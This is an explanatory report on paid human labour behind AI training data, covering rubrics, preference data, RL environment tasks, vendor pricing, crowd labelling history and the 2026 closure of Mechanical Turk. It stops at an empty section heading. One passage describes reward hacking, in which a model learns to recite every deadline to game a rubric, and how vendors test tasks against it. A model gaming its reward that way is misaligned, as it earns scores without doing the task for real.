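# Paid human work on AI training data: a lasting institution or a passing phase?

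## What do people make when they are paid to produce AI training data?

People are paid to make some of the data that AI systems learn from. They tag photographs, write sample answers, choose the better of two chatbot replies, write marking schemes and check one another's work. Anyone who does this is a data worker, whether the pay is a few cents a tag or $150 an hour. What data workers produce has changed a great deal in twenty years, and it is unclear whether AI developers will keep paying for it.

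### Where paid work enters training

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that predicts what comes next in a text. A developer sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word over and over in an enormous quantity of existing text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. Image systems learn from existing pictures in a comparable way. A pretrained language model has absorbed a lot about law, chemistry and other subjects, but it is awkward to use. If a tenant types in a question about a deposit, the model may well continue with three more questions instead of an answer, because pages on tenants' forums tend to continue that way.

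Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. It uses much smaller datasets that people make for the purpose, and most of the paid work happens at this stage. Narrower systems, such as one that finds pedestrians in street photographs, may need purpose-made data from the start.

Developers pay no wages for most pretraining text. A Guardian report, quoted at length in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes models that learn from every corner of the internet, with paid raters of their answers as a middle layer in the supply chain. Users also give developers free judgments of answers when they click a thumbs-up button or rephrase a question that went badly. Researchers can reuse whole conversations too. The roughly 9,000 training prompts in *CARE* (2026) trace back to a collection of real chats between GPT models and unpaid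 users who came for help, and software used those chats to derive checklists for scoring new answers. Models and programs can also generate training data themselves (synthetic data), or compare and score answers in place of people (AI feedback).

### Six products from one tenant's question

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that answers tenants' legal questions. A typical question might be, "I left my apartment in Los Angeles five weeks ago, and the landlord has kept all $1,800 of my deposit to repaint. Can he do that?" Under California law, a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit or itemise the deductions, and cannot charge for ordinary wear. Data workers can make six different things from this question, ordered here very roughly from the least skilled work to the most.

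A label is a tag on a piece of data. A worker reads the tenant's message and marks it "housing", "deposit", "California" and "not urgent". Each tag takes seconds, and a system learns from many of them to sort messages that nobody has read. Labelling continued after chatbots arrived. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Darius Osborne, a young American reporter whose job at Meta is to watch AI-generated videos and mark whether they are clear, free of visual errors and fit to show.

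A demonstration is a worked example for the model to imitate. A housing lawyer writes out the whole reply she would want the tenant to get. It says that the deadline has passed and that old paint is the landlord's responsibility, advises the tenant to send a written demand, and explains how small claims court works. The developer then trains the model to predict her words, much as in pretraining. A demonstration can also be a recording of someone doing a task, such as filling in the court's online form. Demonstrations are slow to make because a person has to produce every word or click.

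In a preference comparison, the model drafts two replies and the worker picks the better one. For example, one reply may be warm and vague, while the other gives the 21-day deadline in its first line. Each record in the data used in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the question, both answers, the choice, and a human-written reason of a sentence or two. Writing the reason adds little work because the worker already needs one to choose.

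Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a chatbot. Reinforcement learning is training by scored trial and error, and in RLHF the scores come from a second model that has learned from the comparisons to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

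A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written by someone who knows the field, for scoring an answer. For the deposit question it might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the landlord had 21 days to return the deposit or itemise deductions | +5 |
| Explains that a tenant does not pay for ordinary wear | +4 |
| Recommends a written demand before going to court | +3 |
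| Asks how long the tenant lived there and whether the walls had damage | +2 |
| Cites a statute or case that does not exist | −8 |

A reply that gets the deadline and the demand letter right but invents a case scores zero out of a possible 14 (5 + 3 − 8).

Rubrics take longer to write than comparisons take to make, but a model can apply the same rubric to any number of answers, whether to test a finished system or to compute a training score. Rubrics don't always capture what an expert sees. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys judge answers to 30 legal tasks, both by comparing them and by scoring them with rubrics. The answers came from one model, prompted to write at three levels of quality. The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where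 1 is perfect) and took less than half the time. Other rubrics might have done better, and differences in quality that come from prompts are a little artificial. Still, legal experts had written these rubrics and other legal experts had reviewed them, so lawyers seem to recognise some qualities of good legal work more easily than they can list them.

The most elaborate product is a task for a training environment, a simulated workplace or piece of software in which a model practises and receives a score. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. For the tenant, the world would be the files of a small advice office, including the lease, the landlord's emails and photographs of the walls. The apps would be copies of a mail program and the court's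 filing site. The task would be to prepare the tenant's claim, and it would come with a way to score the result. Software can check that the form has the right amount and county, and developers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. The covering letter would need to be scored with a rubric. In Foody's own example, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the documents that would surround it. Models fill in much of the text, and the lawyers write questions about, for instance, an oil-tanker company's maximum liability.

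Tasks of this kind become less useful as models improve. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several said a model should succeed at least 2 or 3 times in a hundred. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. The software around the tasks stays useful longer. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas, often for about $20,000 each, as one-time purchases that it can reuse for later models.

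Finally, people make tests. These can consist of the same materials as training data, except that the developer keeps them out of training. A test might be 300 questions from tenants that the chatbot was not trained on, each with its rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) randomly splits 1,704 health questions into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing. Some testers also pose as people with harmful aims, such as a landlord who wants help locking a tenant out. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training material outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one.

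### From order to delivery

Producing training data usually involves three parties. The AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, wants the data. The data vendor recruits people and sells what they make. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as vendors and describes them as labour middlemen. The data worker does the task, generally on a contract that promises no further work.

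A developer whose chatbot is weak on housing law might order a thousand environment tasks from a vendor. To price a task, Foody starts with the cost of labour, such as $1,500 for ten hours at $150 an hour, and Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. He gives a range of $50 to $10,000 per task, while most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000. A developer pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusive rights as it would if the vendor could sell the same material to its rivals.

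The vendor then advertises for California housing lawyers, screens them and sends instructions to those it accepts. One of them builds the deposit case. She gives the lease a move-in date nine years earlier, which makes the repainting charge clearly indefensible, and writes the rubric. Then she runs the developer's model on the task repeatedly. If every answer accounts for the date, she has to make the task harder.

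A second worker now does the task without seeing her answer, which people in the industry call a blind solve. This matters most when the model has failed every attempt, because the failures alone don't show whether the task is hard or impossible. Someone also has to look for ways to exploit the rubric. If it awards five points for mentioning 21 days, a model in training may learn to recite every deadline in the housing code, a kind of cheating that developers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task. According to Foody, Mercor checks for it by running the model on the task ten times, scoring every attempt, and having software and human reviewers assess whether the scores make sense.

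Reviewers also have to check whether a person did the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

After revisions, the vendor delivers the batch, and the developer trains a model on it and measures the effect. The lawyer usually waits in the meantime. The developer may next order work on eviction cases or tax law, or it may order nothing more.

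Developers also hire people directly. The Reuters Institute's article describes Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalist who spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts and tracing how its chatbot had arrived at false statements. The vendor Invisible Technologies paid Bisma Farooq, a freelance reporter in India, by the task to anonymise images, identify whether material was in Urdu or English and flag incorrect language. Vendors also sell ready-made datasets, which people produce before any customer orders them.

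### What could last, and how anyone would know

The question "Will this work last?" can be about a particular task, such as tagging messages by topic, about a form of organisation, or about paid human input in any task and under any arrangement. Forms of organisation include general crowd work, outsourcing and specialist data contracting. In general crowd work, anyone who signs up to an open platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk can take small jobs, usually paid by the piece. An outsourcing firm puts managed teams on a customer's project. Specialist data contracting means paying people with proven professional skill, usually by the hour.

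One kind of data work, or the vendors' role in it, can end while other paid work continues. If models learn to tag tenants' messages reliably, that task ends, but the work of the lawyer writing rubrics may be unaffected. If developers hired all their lawyers directly, the vendors would lose their business while the lawyers' hours stayed the same.

A task appears to be finished when the hours people spend on it fall towards zero while developers keep building the kind of system it serves. But the work can come back because of drift, which means that data and scoring guides lose value as tasks, standards and models change. If California changed its 21-day rule for returning deposits, for example, a lawyer would have to review every deposit rubric again. Judging whether a form of organisation will last requires tracking where money and hours go, since a platform can close in the same year that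 its customers spend more than ever elsewhere.

Total paid human input is the hardest of the three to measure. Hours are the most direct evidence, but few companies publish them. Foody puts Mercor's total at 2.5 million expert hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. That figure is self-reported, covers only one vendor, and excludes people whom developers employ directly.

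Pay and revenue figures are easier to find, but they are also easier to misread. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $130 each. That total could rise because more people are working or because each of them is paid more. Vendors often quote a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Because orders start and stop, revenue over an actual year may be quite different.

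The share of development cost that goes to human work looks very different when measured by company than by task. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Comparing figures from two companies is crude, but it suggests that environments cost about 5% as much as computing, and part of that 5% pays for software and vendors' margins. They also quote an estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of computing during training. A task priced at $200 to $2,000 therefore costs between a twelfth and five-sixths as much as the computing. Neither comparison shows much about how many people do this work, because its share of the cost can shrink while the workforce grows, if spending on computing grows faster.

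## How did crowd work become the usual way to label data?

Before the mid-2000s, researchers who needed labelled data usually trained a small team and supervised it closely. One example is the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English in which every word is tagged with its part of speech so that programs can learn grammar from it. A group at the University of Pennsylvania started the project in 1989 and had tagged more than 4.5 million words by the end of 1992.

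*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes a labelling scheme with 36 parts of speech. New annotators needed up to a month of part-time practice to reach full speed. A program tagged the words first, and people corrected its mistakes. In one sample sentence the program tagged "Battle-tested", the capitalised first word, as a proper noun, and the annotator changed it to an adjective. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tried both correcting the program's tags and tagging from scratch. Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words and tagging from scratch took 44, and the corrected texts had fewer errors (4.0% against 5.4%). Software was therefore already saving more than half the human time on this task in the early 1990s. But the project also needed people to mark how the words in each sentence group into phrases. Annotators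 did this at about 750 words an hour, so a team of five part-timers could cover some 2.5 million words a year.

### An open market for small tasks

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. The company had built it to find duplicate pages in its own product catalogue, and named it after an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player hidden inside. It was meant to let a program call on people for any step that computers did badly.

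A customer, whom Amazon called a requester, posted a batch of small tasks, each a web form. The requester set the pay per task, the number of workers who should do each one, and any entry conditions, such as passing a short test. Workers browsed the listings and did as many tasks as they liked, most for a few cents each. The requester then approved or rejected each submission. A rejection left the worker with no pay for the task and a lower approval rate, and requesters could shut out people with low rates. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, admitted only workers who had completed 20,000 tasks with 98% of their work approved.

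Amazon handled the payments and charged the requester a fee on top. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which had workers pick matching photographs from pages of 48 candidates, paid a 20% fee of $4,060.80, which implies that the workers received about $20,300. By January 2011 more than 500,000 people in over 190 countries had registered, though far fewer were active at any one time. The platform lasted until September 2026.

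A requester could now get thousands of labels overnight without interviewing anyone. But the workers were anonymous and untrained, and nobody knew whether their answers were good enough to use.

### How many untrained workers match an expert?

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested crowd work on five language tasks that already had expert answers. Workers rated the emotions in news headlines, scored the similarity of pairs of words, judged whether one sentence followed from another, decided which of two events came first, and chose the right meaning of "president" in a passage. Ten workers answered each question, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

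People usually cite the result for the headlines. Six experts had already rated these for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings tracked those of the other experts, then how closely the average ratings of two workers, three workers and so on up to ten tracked the experts' ratings. On average, four workers did as well as one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten fell short for fear.

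Four amateurs won't match an expert on every task. The experts' ratings of emotion correlated with each other at only about 0.6, which is not hard to match. On the sentence task, where experts agree with each other 91% to 96% of the time, the majority answer of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time. The researchers had also chosen tasks they expected non-experts to learn easily, with multiple-choice or numeric answers.

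Still, the crowd was sometimes more accurate than the expert labels. In 177 passages about presidents, the majority of workers disagreed with the expert label once, by nine votes to one. That passage was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya, and the expert label wrongly identified him as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one set of workers' labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this is because each set of crowd labels came from several people, whose biases partly cancel out. The training set had only 100 headlines and all the programs predicted badly, so this is weak evidence about larger systems, but the result was encouraging for people with small budgets.

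### ImageNet

Computer vision researchers took the method much further. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted to illustrate most English nouns with photographs. Her group took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, and its candidate pictures from search engines. Most of the pictures were wrong, so people had to check them. For mammals, only 26% of the search results showed the right animal.

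In the slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) calculated how long it would take to check candidate pictures for 40,000 categories. With 10,000 candidates per category, three people checking each picture, and two pictures checked per second, the task would take 600 million seconds, which is 19 years of nonstop work or about 83 years of full-time work.

Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that they first tried using undergraduates to label pictures for ImageNet, then considered having software do part of the work. They decided against software because, they reasoned, a machine-made dataset can only match the best algorithms of its time. That argument depends on people recognising pictures better than programs do, which they clearly did in 2008. That summer the group discovered Mechanical Turk. ImageNet grew from no pictures in July 2008 to 3 million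 by December and 11 million by April 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries had taken part.

Each worker saw a definition with a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that fitted. The number of people who checked each picture varied, because some categories are harder than others. As Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe it, at least ten workers voted on each picture in a first sample from every category. From those votes the researchers calculated how far to trust any combination of answers. The calculation for two of the categories gave these chances that a picture was good:

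| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

For the remaining pictures, the system kept collecting votes until the chance that a picture belonged in its category passed a set threshold. At a 95% threshold, two votes could be enough to confirm a picture of a cat, while a picture of a Burmese cat would need more than three. A separate group of people then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures belonged in them. That figure doesn't count the good pictures that workers had rejected, but there were so many candidates that the loss hardly mattered.

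From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 of the categories. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won by a wide margin, which did much to convince researchers that such networks, and the big labelled datasets they needed, were worth the expense. Crowd labelling soon became routine. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) used Mechanical Turk to label more than 2.5 million individual objects. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, describes researchers using crowds for tasks ranging from naming objects to telling stories about pictures.

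### Getting good answers from unreliable workers

Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right another 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five workers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, but the requester pays two-thirds more.

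Majority voting only works if each worker is right more often than not. On a question that most people get wrong, such as a fine point of contract law, adding workers makes the majority less likely to be right. If each worker is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of five 31.7%.

Workers also have to make their mistakes independently. Suppose everybody mislabels one picture in ten, and workers err independently on the rest, with an overall accuracy still of 80%. A majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and no number of workers can push it past 90%. Shared mistakes are common. One WordNet meaning of "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for keys, and workers who skip the definition will click on pianos and computers. Li's group added a short quiz on the definition to make sure people had read it.

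Requesters can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, each task had 480 candidate pictures, about 360 of which came from the original ImageNet category, and a submission failed if the worker had selected less than a third of those. Known answers also let requesters weight workers' votes by accuracy. In a simple version described by Snow and colleagues, a worker who is right a fraction *a* of the time gets a vote of weight log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five people who are right 60% of the time, and someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. They used a fuller version, which raised accuracy by about 4 points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task.

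Known answers cost money because an expert has to supply them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) described a way to do without them a quarter of a century before Mechanical Turk opened. The paper dealt with cases in which several doctors take a patient's history, their records disagree, and nobody knows the truth. Applied to labels, the method can start with the majority answers as a first guess. It compares each worker's answers with these to estimate how often that worker makes each kind of mistake. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to workers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

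A worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the last step can overturn a majority. I have only added the cats. Suppose that 20% of the candidate pictures show a Burmese cat, and that the method has estimated these habits for three workers:

| Worker | Says yes to a Burmese cat | Says yes to anything else | Answer to this picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
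| C | 90% | 20% | No |

If the picture shows a Burmese cat, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of pictures that show one gives 0.00975. If the picture shows something else, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the remaining 80% of pictures gives 0.0768. The second number is almost eight times the first, so the chance that the picture shows a Burmese cat is only 11%, although two of the three workers said yes. The chance is this low largely because worker C, who said no, is reliable. If half the pictures had shown Burmese cats, it would still have been only 34%.

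Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on 45 English words with many meanings. They had 228 crowd workers choose the word's meaning in about 1,000 sentences per word, with up to 25 workers on each sentence. They then compared the results with earlier labels from trained college students. As far as they could tell, a single student's label was no more informative than a single crowd worker's. The students' work had cost about $0.70 per finished label, while the crowd's cost $0.33, even with many workers labeling the same sentence.

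The Dawid–Skene method still assumes that workers err independently of one another given the true answer, so it can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes. It will instead rate the few who got the answer right as less accurate. It also can't repair a badly defined category. For the verb "meet", the students often chose "fill or meet a want or need" where most of the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of WordNet dropped the meaning that the crowd had preferred.

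### Why buyers moved to managed labour

The $0.33 covered only payments to workers. Passonneau and Carpenter had also spent six months of a twelve-month project on software and trial runs. A university group could spare that time, but a company that just wanted labels had good reason to pay someone else to do this work.

Dolores Labs of San Francisco was one of the first firms to sell this service. It had supported Snow and colleagues' study, and Li's slides list it as ImageNet's Mechanical Turk partner. It became CrowdFlower in 2009. CrowdFlower sent its customers' tasks to several crowds, mixed in test questions, dropped the workers who failed them and delivered the combined answers. It renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018, and a year later Appen bought it for $175 million, plus up to $125 million more if it did well. A linguist had founded Appen in Sydney in 1996 to supply speech data,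 and the company had grown by recruiting part-time contractors around the world to transcribe recordings and rate search results.

Self-driving cars brought much more money into labelling, but the work was poorly suited to an open market. Many of these cars carry a lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and records each reflection as a point in space. A labeller has to draw a three-dimensional box around the points that belong to each car, cyclist and pedestrian, and track each one from frame to frame, even while a passing lorry hides it. The customer also needs everyone to follow the same rules on, for example, whether a woman pushing a bicycle is one object or two, and whether the box around a car should include an open door. Someone who drops in to earn a few cents has little reason to learn a long rulebook, and may not be there the next day. Car companies also had deadlines, and didn't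 want to show footage from their prototypes to strangers.

Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded in San Francisco in 2016, built its early business on these customers. They sent in images and lidar recordings, and Scale recruited and trained workers, checked their work and returned the finished labels. Investors valued the company at $7.3 billion in 2021. Scale still relied heavily on a crowd, but its customers no longer dealt with that crowd directly. Through its own platform, Remotasks, Scale trained people in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya and generally paid them by the task.

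### The "last mile"

As this business grew, some researchers began to argue that automation would always need it. The best-known version of the argument is in *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, who had studied workers on four platforms in India and the United States. They call the gap between what software can do and what its users expect of it the last mile of automation, and say that companies fill it with people. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and the software can no longer match his selfie to the photograph on file. A worker in India compares the two pictures and decides whether he can drive that day. Gray and Suri argue that people will still be needed even as particular tasks disappear, because once software learns to handle a case like this, companies try something more ambitious and a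 new gap opens.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, treats ImageNet's labelling as a case of ghost work. In the yearly ImageNet contest, the winning error rate at sorting pictures fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, below the 5.1% a human scored on the same test. Demand for picture labels did not fall as accuracy improved, because researchers went on to want boxes around objects, then exact outlines, then descriptions of what the people in the picture were doing. For one contest, Li and Deng needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 pictures, which would have taken 80 million yes-or-no answers. They avoided most of these questions by asking general ones first. If a picture contained no animals, for example, they didn't need to ask whether it contained a cat.

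But Gray and Suri were generalising from a period in which people could still do nearly all of these tasks better than software. Their argument is also about whether new tasks appear, not how many hours they take. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which it had trained on people's demonstrations and preference comparisons. Producing these was the next big new task at the edge of what software could do, as *Ghost Work* would predict, but OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors to do it. It found them through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork and chose them with a screening test. ImageNet had used 49,000 workers, although most of them probably did very little each.

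## Why did Mechanical Turk close?

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in stages. On 30 July 2026 it stopped taking new customers and told existing users the change would not affect them. On 25 August it announced it would shut the whole platform on 30 September, and it did. Requesters then had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work and award bonuses. Under Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), any work still unreviewed by then counted as approved.

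Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing division that ran Mechanical Turk, gave five weeks' notice of the closure, though it typically gives customers twelve months to leave a service it is ending. Krystal Kauffman had worked full time on the platform before becoming an organiser with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls that only a fraction of users saw a banner about the closure. Most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another, and Amazon's email followed two days later.

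Accounts differ on what happened to SageMaker Ground Truth, which manages labelling jobs, and Augmented AI, which passes a model's doubtful results to a person for checking. Both AWS services could send tasks to Mechanical Turk. AWS closed both to new customers on 30 July but has not shut either down. Existing customers can carry on as before, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* and *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I*. In November neither service was on *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services with an end date. On 30 September they lost only their access to Mechanical Turk's workers, so a customer who wants pictures labelled through Ground Truth now has to use its own staff or hire a labelling company.

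### Trouble before chatbots

Amazon has given no reason for the closure beyond "an assessment" of its services. Journalists and former workers have suggested that rivals took the platform's workers and customers, that AI took over its simple tasks, that its answers had become unreliable, and that Amazon had neglected it.

The unreliability is well documented and began years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By 2016 nearly half the studies in top psychology journals used Mechanical Turk, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023). In 2018 researchers noticed that a large share of respondents weren't reading the questions. Many agreed with a statement and then with its opposite.

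Part of the trouble was that Amazon did little to screen workers beyond recording their approval rates. Academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, however carelessly, so a worker who produces rubbish can keep a good record. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* identifies this weakness in its review of recruitment platforms.

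Rivals built businesses on fixing this. Prolific, which started in Britain in 2014, checks people before they can take part in studies. CloudResearch vetted Mechanical Turk's own workers and sold researchers access to those who passed. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared people from five sources on the same survey and calculated the cost per person who answered properly. Mechanical Turk was famous for being cheap, but each such person cost $4.36 there, compared with $2.00 on CloudResearch and $1.90 on Prolific.

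Mechanical Turk still had good workers. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 people in 2024. Those whom Amazon had designated "masters" for their past performance almost never missed attention-check questions. Hiring only masters would have solved the quality problem for many labelling jobs, but it suited psychologists less well because they often want people who haven't already taken hundreds of surveys.

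### How many workers were using AI?

News reports on the closure repeated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers had been using AI. The figure comes from a single task in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers to shorten the abstracts of medical papers, as an earlier study had done on the platform before ChatGPT existed.

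The researchers looked for AI use in two ways. Software on the task page logged keystrokes, which showed whether a worker had typed a summary or pasted it in. Pasting alone is weak evidence, since some people write in another window. So the researchers also trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into types, on summaries that workers had written for the earlier study and summaries that ChatGPT had written. They then used it to classify the new summaries. Combining both kinds of evidence, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

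The sample was tiny, with 46 summaries from 44 workers, so the range amounts to between 15 and 21 summaries. Summarising is also close to the worst case for chatbot use, because it is slow to do by hand and a chatbot does it well in seconds. A worker clicking on pictures of cats has little reason to consult a chatbot, since asking takes longer than clicking. Veselovsky and his colleagues warned that their result might not hold for tasks less suited to a language model.

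Two newer studies show that workers' use of AI depends heavily on the platform and the task. The first, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), surveyed about 50 Americans from Mechanical Turk and 50 from Prolific about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. All had approval rates above 98% and were paid $1.25 for five minutes. The study logged keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and counted workers who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer. They made up under 10% of the Prolific group and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk group. No individual case could be confirmed, and the groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

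Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had far better evidence about Prolific. In their study, 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and Prolific records, so the researchers could check whether someone had consulted ChatGPT while working on a particular study. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over the period. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

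The 1% figure may be too low because it excludes help from other companies' chatbots, which most of these people also used, and because people who cheat constantly may be less willing to donate their records. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly, which probably raises the figure. It also counts submissions, while the earlier figures count people and come from surveys or tasks that required writing. Roughly 1% is a reasonable starting estimate for the share of Prolific submissions that involved AI, but the share is likely much higher for long written tasks.

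Nobody has comparable records for Mechanical Turk, so the share of AI-assisted work there is unknown. Xu and Malkin found a hint that AI was only part of the problem. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but data quality got worse. Apparently, some workers who had been pasting in chatbot answers did not intend to write good ones themselves.

### Neglect, competition and automation

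Amazon made some attempt to keep Mechanical Turk current. In 2018 it began promoting the platform as a source of AI training data within SageMaker, its set of tools for building models (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*). But SageMaker customers could not use Mechanical Turk to label video frames, lidar data, or anything that contained personal information (AWS, *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*). These restrictions excluded much of the work that self-driving car companies were buying from Scale AI.

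Workers say Amazon neglected the platform. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into improving it as competitors appeared, and that many workers had moved to those competitors (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Kauffman says that some automatic suspensions were mistaken, and that the security system could ban relatives for sharing an internet address. She told Computer Weekly that some suspended workers followed advice to open new accounts and lost every qualification they had earned. Requesters relied on those qualifications to find good workers, so such mistakes would have made the quality problem worse.

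Both women campaigned against Amazon's treatment of workers, so they are hardly neutral, but other evidence fits their account. In July 2026 AWS was still advertising a workforce of over 500,000, the same number Amazon had given in January 2011. It has never published a recent count of active workers. AWS also closed at least nine SageMaker features to new customers on the same day, including Mechanical Turk, according to the cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026). Most of the others, such as a tool for finding faults in a model's training, have nothing to do with hiring people. AWS had made a similar round of closures in 2025, which InfoQ (2025) attributed to a decision to drop products that few customers used.

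A general clear-out explains what AWS did in July better than what it did in September, because by November AWS had not given any of the other eight features an end date. AWS may have treated Mechanical Turk differently because little-used software costs almost nothing to leave running, whereas a marketplace needs people to handle payments, tax forms, disputes and fraud. Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

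Ground Truth organises labelling, and Mechanical Turk was one of the places it could find labellers. SiliconANGLE (2026) was therefore wrong to argue in July that Amazon no longer needed Mechanical Turk because Ground Truth did the same job. Amazon also closed Ground Truth to new customers, which it would be unlikely to do if it were promoting Ground Truth as a replacement.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) puts more weight on automation, because AI systems now do some of the simple tasks that the platform once gave to people. This must be partly true. If a worker can paste a task into a chatbot and get paid for the result, the requester can usually skip the worker, and models now match crowd workers on many kinds of labelling. But Amazon never published how many tasks of each kind the platform handled, so nobody outside the company can calculate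 how much work disappeared this way. Pawloski said that insurance and travel companies were still using Mechanical Turk for data work when Amazon announced the closure, and had to scramble for alternatives.

Judging by the order of events, automation was probably not the original cause. Car companies had taken their labelling elsewhere by the late 2010s, and researchers were complaining about bad data by 2018. Better-run competitors and Amazon's neglect account for those losses. Chatbots then gave the remaining customers another reason to leave, because they could do some of the tasks and made written answers harder to trust.

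### Appen's decline

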